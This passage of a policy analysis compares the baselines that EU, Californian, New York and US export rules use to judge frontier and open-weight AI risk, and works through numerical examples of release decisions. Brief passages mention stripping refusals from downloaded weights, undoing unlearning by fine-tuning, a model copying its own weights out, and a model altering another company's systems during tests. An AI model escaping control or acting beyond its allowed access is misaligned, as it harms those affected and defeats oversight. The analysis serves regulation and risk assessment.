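The new model must then be "similarly safe or safer" than the reference, which has three conditions of its own:

- **Scenarios:** The developer does not foresee any materially different way for the risk to cause harm.
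- **Scores:** On quick, up-to-date tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model never scores higher than the reference. The developer may disregard negligible errors, and minor increases that add no material risk.
- **Other differences:** No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably add material risk, and there is no other reason to expect an increase.

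The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for whatever it does not know about the reference.

These conditions should prevent a developer from using a hosted model as the reference when releasing that model's weights. Both versions would get the same test scores, but people who downloaded the weights could remove the refusals and avoid all monitoring, which would be both a loss of safeguards and a new route to harm. The code does not discuss this case, but it lists release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards among the sources of systemic risk.

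### Lighter duties, and how a model can lose them

Most of the duties that the status lightens involve scrutiny from outside the company:

| Usual duty | When the developer can skip it |
|---|---|
| Have independent evaluators test the model as part of the full risk assessment | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe |
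| Send the AI Office an updated report every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | Only if the model is similarly safe on every risk the company has identified |
| Publish a summary of the report where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | If the model is similarly safe |

The developer still has to identify the model's risks, report serious incidents and explain to the AI Office why both sets of conditions hold.

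Repeating all this work for a near-copy of an older model would be wasteful. But the developer decides whether the comparison holds, and the status removes the outside testers, who would be most likely to find a mistake. That leaves the AI Office as the main check. The drafters wrote that its technical staff were exceptional but few, and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

Allowing minor increases could let risk creep up if each lightly assessed model became the reference for the next. The code's wording suggests that a model that used the shortcut cannot become a reference until its developer completes the skipped steps. A newer model can be a reference only after its developer has completed the full assessment, and the code treats those steps as part of it. The Commission should state this restriction explicitly to keep the baseline stable.

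A reference can also lose its status, for instance if an incident shows that its risks were never acceptable. A developer that relied on it then has six months to find another reference or accept the full duties, including the parts of the assessment it skipped. If the model's weights are already public, completing the assessment then is too late to stop their release. A more cautious rule for open-weight models would require the full assessment before publication whenever there was serious doubt about the reference.

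### Why a rival's closed model makes a poor reference

The code assumes that a company has sufficient visibility into its own models and into any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A company almost never has that information about a competitor's closed model. It can send the model requests and read published test results, but it can't examine the architecture, test a version without refusals or inspect the filters around the model.

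The company could still try to prove sufficient visibility another way, since the code does not require access to the weights. But its safety margin would have to cover everything the rival kept secret, so a new model would have to be clearly weaker to pass.

A rival's open-weight model is easier to examine, but it also has to meet the history condition. Llama 3.1 405B was available a year before the code, so it could qualify if nothing suggested that its risks were unacceptable. A model released in 2026 could not qualify if its developer had never reported to the AI Office.

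These limits are the best feature of the code's approach. Several companies' own frameworks let them weaken their safeguards because a competitor was careless. Under the code, a careless new release cannot serve as a reference, so other companies cannot use it to justify skipping outside testing.

### The exemption from security duties

The code uses a much looser comparison to decide which models' weights must be protected from theft. Signatories normally have to defend their models against threats that include criminal groups and disloyal employees. The code's benchmark for an outside group is roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. But a model is exempt from all the security duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights the public can download.

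The European Commission's text gives no reason for the exemption, but the likely reason is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. The public model does not need to have passed any assessment, and the company claiming the exemption needs no special knowledge of it.

An invented example shows how the two rules differ. A company plans to sell access to a new closed model. Its older model completed the full assessment, and a rival that never reported to the AI Office has published the weights of a stronger model.

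| Test score | General ability | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New closed model | 65 | 49 | 52 |
| Company's older model | 66 | 50 | 40 |
| Rival's open-weight model, published in 2026 | 75 | 58 | 60 |

The company can use its older model as the reference for biological weapons. The new model scores slightly lower on both relevant tests, so if the other conditions hold, the company can skip outside evaluation for that risk. It can't skip outside evaluation for cyberattacks, because the new model scores 12 points higher at hacking. The rival's model is better at everything, but it fails the history condition, so the company can't use it as a reference.

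However, the new model qualifies for the security exemption because the rival's model beats it on every test. The company therefore no longer has to protect the new model's weights under the code.

The two results are compatible. Stealing the new model would give an attacker nothing better than the rival's free one, but selling the new model to millions of people could still cause harm, so it makes sense to keep testing it.

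The exemption is harder to apply if the rival's model scores only 45 at hacking. The new model is then weaker in general but better at one dangerous task, and the code does not explain how to combine the scores. Someone who wanted a hacking tool would have a reason to steal the new model, so the company should claim the exemption only if its model is inferior in every ability that matters for a systemic risk.

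The code compares single versions of models, so the choice of version matters. A company should compare versions without safeguards, because a thief who has the weights can train away refusals. Otherwise, a public version that refuses most hacking requests could look less capable than an open-weight model that it would outperform once its refusals were removed.

Substitution also fails to justify one part of the exemption. The security duties include measures to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company's systems. Such an escape is dangerous because of what the model does rather than what a thief gains, so the danger remains even if a more capable model is available on the internet.

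### California's exclusion for public information

California's SB 53 was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons capable of mass casualties, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

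According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, the definition excludes risks from information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from "a source other than a foundation model". This is a pre-AI baseline, though it applies only to information.

The exclusion covers an answer in which a frontier model repeats a procedure from a textbook in a public library. If the model instead works out why a user's experiment failed, the risk can still count, because no textbook is likely to contain substantially similar advice. The exclusion also doesn't cover a cyberattack that the model carries out by itself, because the risk there comes from what the model does.

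Under California's wording, a developer can't exclude a risk by showing that other AI models give the same advice about the failed experiment, even if those models are free, open-weight and released by many companies. California's baseline is therefore stricter than NTIA's category of ordinary tools, which included small AI models alongside search engines.

The exclusion may have a gap, because it has no cutoff date and people can post a model's answers on ordinary websites. If a chatbot gave a dangerous explanation in March and it was on a public web page by June, a developer might argue that the web page was now the source. A court could still treat the foundation model as the true source. Legislators could avoid the dispute by excluding AI-generated material, although it is often hard to prove where a text came from.

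A risk that meets the definition triggers duties to plan and report, but the comparison does not decide whether a developer may release a model. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, according to CalMatters, send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers make the comparison first, when they decide what to assess. The state can challenge them later, since violations can lead to civil penalties, according to AGORA's summary of the law.

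### New York's test of a developer's contribution

New York's original RAISE Act defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons capable of mass casualties or through certain crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. When another person inflicted the harm, the Act attributed it to the developer only if the developer's activities had made it substantially easier or more likely.

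That clause called for a comparison between what happened and what would have happened without the developer. Unlike California's exclusion, it allowed a post-AI baseline, because it did not rule out other AI models as part of the alternative. A developer could have argued that an attacker would otherwise have used a rival's open-weight model, so its own release had made the attack no easier.

New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, so the current version likely has a similar exclusion. The original wording is still a useful warning to legislators. Two courts applying the seemingly clear standard "substantially easier" could reach opposite verdicts on the same release if one compared it with the internet of 2022 and the other with everything criminals could download that day.

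### The export rule that tied closed models to open ones

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) contained the most explicit link between closed and open-weight models. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Officials would normally refuse the licence unless the recipient was based in one of a few allied countries.

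The rule exempted published weights. The bureau's two main reasons were that the best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. It mentioned benefits such as independent safety research and translation tools that small companies had built on open models. The comparison with the best closed models supported the exemption, but the exemption would not have ended automatically if open models had caught up. The government only promised to keep monitoring them.

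The rule also uses open-weight models to set the licensing threshold for closed ones. In its explanation, the bureau said it would not require a licence for closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, because nobody would have a reason to divert them. The same substitution argument fits the EU's security exemption, and it is a good argument in both cases because both rules try to prevent people from obtaining weights.

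The operative text did not compare the models' abilities directly, however. It converted the open model's ability into an amount of computation. Let *C* be the number of operations used to train a closed model. Let *K* be the number needed, with the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matches the best open-weight model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. The closed model needed a licence only if

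**C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ K**

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 80 and *K* is 3 × 10^26. A company with better, secret training methods might reach a score of 90 with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its model would be exempt even though it was more capable than anything the public could download. A less efficient company might use 4 × 10^26 operations and score only 70. It would need a licence even though anyone who might steal its model could already download a better one.

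The first error was likely to be common. The bureau noted that closed developers' private advances let them get more capability from the same computation, so a comparison based on published methods would tend to exempt closed models that were more capable than the open one.

The rule made this worse by not lowering *K* when training methods improved. If researchers later published a way to reach a score of 80 with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, *K* would stay at 3 × 10^26, and companies could use the new method to train much stronger models without crossing the limit. The bureau accepted this weakness to give exporters certainty.

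In its commentary *The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff writes that the resulting scale could "float upwards" with published models. Exporters could classify their own models using guidance from the bureau or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask the bureau to decide. The firm suggested that exporters might dread classifying a closed model against an open one.

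At first the link to open models would have made little difference, because the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and the fixed number probably set the limit. But the comparison included open models from any country, so a Chinese company could eventually have loosened American export controls by publishing a strong enough model.

Under a second provision, a company could train an open-weight model further and keep the result closed without a licence, provided the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of *K*, whichever was larger. With *K* at 3 × 10^26, the limit would have been 7.5 × 10^25 operations. This limit would also have risen as better open-weight models raised *K*.

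NTIA had drawn a similar line when it recommended audits in 2024, especially of closed models more capable than advanced open-weight ones. The best open-weight model is a sensible dividing line for both early warning and export control. Regulators need to examine the closed models ahead of it to get early warning, and they can exempt those behind it from export controls.

Exporters were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it that month. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists the rule as defunct.

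### One careless release under every rule

Suppose a developer outside the EU publishes the weights of a model more capable than any closed one, and has never sent the AI Office a report. The model becomes part of the EU's frontier, so some older models may no longer match the most advanced ones. It cannot serve as a safe reference model, but its release means that signatories of the code no longer have to protect the weights of their less capable models. In California, its answers do not count as an alternative source of information. Under New York's original wording, other developers could have cited it to show that their own models made an attack no easier. Under the export rule, its release could have let American companies send more powerful closed models abroad without a licence.

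| Rule | Comparator | Does it move? | Who makes the comparison? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-impact capabilities | The most advanced general-purpose models | Yes, with the frontier | The developer and the Commission | A model that matches them can face systemic-risk duties |
| EU code, safe reference model | An assessed model, or one on the market before the code | Only when a developer chooses another eligible reference | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | Less outside testing and reporting |
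| EU code, security exemption | Any one more capable model with downloadable weights | Yes, with open-weight releases | The developer | No duty under the code to protect the weights |
| California SB 53 | Public information from sources other than foundation models | Yes, as public information grows | The developer, subject to challenge by the state | The risk does not count as catastrophic |
| New York RAISE Act, original version | What an attacker could have done without the developer | Yes, with the available tools | The developer, subject to challenge by the state | The harm counts only if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely |
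| US export rule of 2025, rescinded | The computation needed to match the best open-weight model | Upwards only | The exporter, using official guidance, or the bureau | Closed models below the limit need no licence |

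## What would a regulator have to specify to make a baseline workable?

California's exclusion for public information has no cut-off date, and the EU's code of practice doesn't specify whether "lowering the barriers" to an attack means the barriers of 2023 or today's. Two careful assessors could therefore test the same model and reach opposite verdicts. A regulator can reduce that risk by making nine choices before testing begins. The last column of the table gives workable options for a rule on whether a developer may publish a model's weights.

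| Choice | What the regulator must settle | A workable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the result will decide | Whether this developer may publish these weights |
| Comparators | Which tools belong in the baseline | Everything the likely attackers could use if the developer did not publish, including foreign models |
| Reference date | The date by which those tools had to be available | The day of the decision, with a separate fixed date for tracking total risk |
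| Safeguards | Whether models keep their refusals and filters during the tests | Off for open weights; on for closed services, with skilled testers trying to get past them |
| Tests | Which tasks, tools and extra training to use | The same for every model |
| Margin | How far a release may exceed the baseline | A number for each kind of harm, fixed before testing |
| Measurer | Who runs the tests | A laboratory independent of the developer |
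| Burden of proof | Who loses if the result is unclear | The developer for weapons that could kill thousands, the regulator for lesser harms |
| Repetition | What triggers a new comparison | A material change in the model, the public weights or a closed service's safeguards |

### One release, five verdicts

Suppose a developer applies to publish a model that solves 46 of 100 dangerous tasks, and the rule lets a release exceed the baseline by no more than 5 tasks.

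| Baseline | Tasks solved | New model's lead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model without safeguards | 58 | −12 | Pass |
| Best public weights | 42 | 4 | Pass |
| Best non-dual-use model | 20 | 26 | Fail |
| Closed model with safeguards | 15 | 31 | Fail |
| People without AI | 12 | 34 | Fail |

The public weights are the most relevant of these baselines for a decision on publication. If the regulator refuses the application, attackers can still solve 42 of the tasks with a model they can download. They can solve only 15 with the closed model because of its safeguards. The closed model solves 58 without them, but usually only the company's own staff can use it that way.

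However, the release passes against public weights only if the margin of 5 means five tasks. If it means 5%, the limit is about 44 tasks (5% more than 42), and the release would fail.

Total scores also don't show which tasks each model solves. Suppose the best public model solves 42 tasks and the allowed margin is 5. A new model that solves 10 tasks the public model cannot, but fails 6 that it can, scores 46 and passes. Yet an attacker with both models can solve 52 tasks, 10 more than before and twice the margin. If other public models already solve 7 of those 10, the release adds only 3 and is within the margin. The regulator should therefore compare a release, task by task, with everything existing tools can do between them, not only with the best single model.

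The 100 tasks are also only a sample of what attackers might try. With the same 10 and 6 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the new model's lead over the best public model runs from about 4 points behind to 12 points ahead. The regulator can't prove from this that the lead is more than 5 points, and the developer can't prove that it isn't. The release therefore goes ahead if the regulator has the burden of proof and is blocked if the developer has it. NTIA found the evidence on open weights similarly inconclusive in 2024.

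More tasks would help, but perhaps not enough. If the two models kept differing on the same share of tasks, the developer would need more than 6,000 tasks to show that a true lead of 4 points was below 5, and about 250 if its model had no lead. A regulator should therefore choose the margin and the number of tasks together, because a margin smaller than the test's error turns the rule into a ban if the developer has the burden of proof, or a formality if the regulator does.

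### Safeguards and dates

The closed model's two scores, 58 and 15, are extremes, and a determined attacker would probably get a result between them. If skilled testers could get the guarded service to solve 41 tasks, the new model's lead would shrink to 5 and the release would pass against that baseline too. The rule therefore has to specify how skilled the testers are and how many hours they get.

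The regulator should give little weight to the new model's own refusals. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that researchers have broken leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge by training it further on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data works better, because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. But a user can supply the missing information through a search tool, so the regulator should credit the developer for filtering only if the model still performs badly when testers give it that tool.

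A rule that calls for testing a model "after fine-tuning by an attacker" is too vague, because two laboratories could follow it and produce quite different scores. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that even a standard attack of this kind can vary in the training algorithm, the number of training steps and the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights.

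The reference date can also change whether a model passes. Suppose the public model that solves 42 tasks came out in October, and the best one before it solved 34. The new model leads September's best public model by 12 tasks, so it fails if the baseline is set in September. But if the baseline is always the latest public model, a developer that fails in October can wait for a rival to publish something better and pass in December, so a rule with a moving baseline also needs a limit on total risk.

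Because baselines keep changing after a decision, the rule should let a refused developer reapply when better public models appear, and let the regulator reopen an approval. Suppose the regulator approves a release because testers got the guarded service to complete 41 tasks. The service's provider then repairs its safeguards, which brings the score back down to 15 and widens the new model's lead from 5 tasks to 31. If the developer has not yet published the weights, the regulator should repeat the comparison.

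### Testing in proportion to the closed frontier

Recent proposals for governing open-weight models specify some of these choices and leave others to whoever applies them. Under the November 2026 framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI, a model gets the closest scrutiny if it exceeds the best closed models, standard tests and shared safety guidance if it equals them, and the lightest scrutiny if it is well below them.

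The baseline is the closed frontier, but the result depends heavily on whether closed models are judged with or without their safeguards. In the invented case, the new model is 12 tasks behind the unguarded closed model, which might put it in the lightest category, but 31 tasks ahead of the guarded one, which would put it in the heaviest. The framework describes these categories in terms of "capabilities", which suggests using the unguarded score, but it also lets assessors judge closed models as their providers run them. The categories also have no numerical boundaries, so an assessor would have to decide whether 12 tasks behind counts as "well below".

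A separate part of the framework sorts models into three zones by risk. Developers may publish the weights of a green-zone model with ordinary precautions. They should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers. They should suspend the release of a red-zone model. A model's zone depends on an overall judgment about where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm.

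Including society's defences is sensible, but the framework does not specify which society's defences to count. Under it, the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the resilience of "the receiving society", yet published weights reach every society at once. A country whose hospitals have strong cyber defences could reasonably put a model in the green zone and allow its release, exposing hospitals elsewhere. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the regulator should at least consider the places with the weakest defences that the harm could reach.

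The framework's choice of baseline also affects which dangers it covers. It leaves loss of control out of its list of risks from open-weight release because there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this danger worse than a closed release would. NTIA's comparison also leaves out dangers that open and closed models share. The omission matters less in the framework because its separate red lines cover loss of control.

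### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, proposes matching a model's openness to its demonstrated safety. Developers would publish weights only if they had credible evidence that they could effectively mitigate the risks. They might release more dangerous models only to a restricted group.

This standard is nearly absolute, since the report rejects "precedent" as a reason for openness. In the invented case, the developer couldn't justify its release by pointing to public weights that already solve 42 tasks. It would have to show that a model that solves 46 is safe to release. The proposal avoids risk creep, but it could block a release that would give attackers almost nothing new.

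A regulator adopting this baseline would have to define "credible evidence" and "effectively mitigated", and decide which models need to go through the process. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times as large as others, and they argue against judging such different models under one label. They also found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company could freely release a model that another considered too dangerous.

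### Proportional evaluation

In May 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a proposal that focuses on the tests. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly use evaluation methods that were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of the criteria they label PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

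That finding matters for any baseline built on public weights, because if developers have not tested the existing models properly, the score of 42 in the invented case may be too low, and a new release may seem to add more risk than it does. RAND's summary of the proposal compares testing practices rather than models, and it doesn't specify a comparator or a passing score. Better tests would make the five scores more reliable, but a regulator would still have to choose among the five verdicts.

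"Proportional" also has a legal meaning in EU law, which requires regulators to keep their demands in proportion to their aims. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) warns that regulators have little guidance on how much evaluation effort they can legally justify. Demanding 6,000 tasks to settle a one-point difference might be reasonable for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it would be hard to defend for one that writes phishing emails.

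### A safe harbour for scheduled releases

In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed giving leading American AI companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security, including against the copying of their models. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The think tank argues that developers now choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around.

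The proposal calls for independent evaluators. It makes a commercial comparison with Chinese open-weight models, but its summary doesn't name a baseline for the risk evaluation. If evaluators used the best public weights, most scheduled releases of older models might pass. By Raschka's measure, the best public model is about three months behind the closed frontier, so a model published six months after launch would usually be weaker than one people could already download, at least in general ability. The same release might fail by a wide margin if evaluators compared it with the company's own guarded service.

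A company that would lose its antitrust protection by missing a scheduled release would also have a strong reason to argue for a lenient baseline. Congress could avoid this by letting a company keep the protection when a model fails, provided the company publishes a safer version later.

### The same tests for open and closed models

Another approach starts by treating open and closed models equally. In July 2026, Anthropic said it did not want a ban on open weights as a category, and called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models of both kinds. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit commercially from costs imposed on open-weight rivals, but the proposal would apply to its own models too.

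A recent case supports testing open and closed models equally, according to a commentary in Tech Policy Press. During cybersecurity tests, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and in the commentary's view it would make no sense to test it less rigorously for that reason.

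That is a good argument about who should undergo testing, but it doesn't settle what counts as passing. The same score can justify different decisions depending on whether the developer can withdraw the model. A regulator would also have to define "sufficiently" capable, preferably with a threshold that, unlike the EU's, doesn't shift as the most advanced models improve.

### Closed models the regulator cannot inspect

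Anyone can download public weights and check the score of 42, but only the closed model's developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can check the score of 58, because that requires testing the model without its safeguards. An outside tester, who has to test the closed model with its safeguards on, might report a score of 15 and conclude that the new open-weight model was far ahead of the closed frontier.

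The US government has some access to closed models through voluntary reviews that began in 2026. Fortune reports that officials told companies to submit versions as close to launch-ready as possible. Regulators can use such a version to measure what attackers can get from the service with its safeguards in place, but it may not show what the model could do without refusals.

The reviews would also provide a poorly defined baseline. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the unpublished framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so a developer could not know which models its own would have to match. In Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". Regulators must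 keep some information about the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers, but they can publish the comparators, the margin and the method.

Regulators outside the United States have even less access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises American limits on foreign access to closed models with advanced cyber abilities. The limits also shut out other countries' AI safety institutes, which weakens the evidence available to everyone. According to Conner, it was unclear as of October whether the White House framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A European regulator whose rules used the closed frontier as a baseline could lose permission to measure it.

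Providers could run a standard set of tests on their own models under supervision and report the scores confidentially. If they refuse, models with public weights are the better baseline, because the regulator, the developer and outside critics can all repeat the measurement.

### Foreign releases

A regulator can include foreign models in its baseline even if it has no power over their developers. The American reviews depend on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Whether to restrict the use of Chinese models inside the United States is a separate dispute about access and government purchasing.

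The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that foreign open models will remain available regardless of American policy, and that closed models can provide much of the same written help with weapons. It adds that an attacker also needs practical expertise, materials, equipment and a laboratory. The argument about foreign models is strong when they are as capable as the American model under review. The argument about closed models assumes that their safeguards often fail. In the invented case, it would hold if attackers could get nearly 58 tasks from the closed service, but not if they could get only 15.

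A Tech Policy Press commentary argues that banning dangerous open weights could improve public safety, as gun control can even though some criminals still get guns. Attackers usually download weights from a hosting site such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and American law can reach many of the companies that provide these services. The commentary accepts that companies and data centres abroad are largely out of reach. It recommends cooperating with China and making access to the American market depend on passing the tests.

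Restrictions on hosting and cloud companies would still do little about models small enough to run at home. Export controls have similar limits. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can work after a model is published only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

The regulator should count a banned model in the baseline only for attackers who can still get it. Suppose a foreign developer publishes weights that solve 60 tasks. While attackers can easily get them, releasing a domestic model that solves 46 may add nothing. If a ban keeps the foreign weights away from most attackers, those attackers are back to solving 42 tasks, and the domestic release would add to what they can do.

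### Free-speech objections in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and lawyers disagree about whether model weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for machines. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, and that courts should therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction to serve a compelling purpose and go no further than necessary.

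Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* falls between these two positions. It questions whether a model's answers are communications from one person to another, since a chatbot can produce opinions that nobody at its developer holds. But it accepts that some laws on AI systems and their weights could be unconstitutional.

A licensing rule might fail in court even if model weights are not protected speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but it also describes limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint. A prior restraint blocks publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts are especially suspicious of it. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and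 recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. According to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026), a series of Supreme Court rulings has already left only a narrow route for federal regulation.

These objections affect who bears the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film censor had to prove that a film was not protected by the First Amendment, and that the procedure had to ensure a prompt final decision by a court. If judges treated weights like films, an American regulator might be unable to make developers prove that publication was safe. The regulator would then lose in the invented example, because 100 tasks could not show whether the new model's lead was above or below 5 points.

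The choice of baseline could matter in court too. A government defending its refusal of a licence would probably have to show that the refusal prevented real harm. If it cited the model's lead of 34 tasks over people without AI, the developer could reply that attackers could already solve 42 tasks with weights they had downloaded. A regulator should therefore prepare to defend the comparison with public weights. A duty to test and report would probably be easier to uphold than a licence requirement, because the developer could still publish the model. But if the results were bad, the government would have to rely on other measures.
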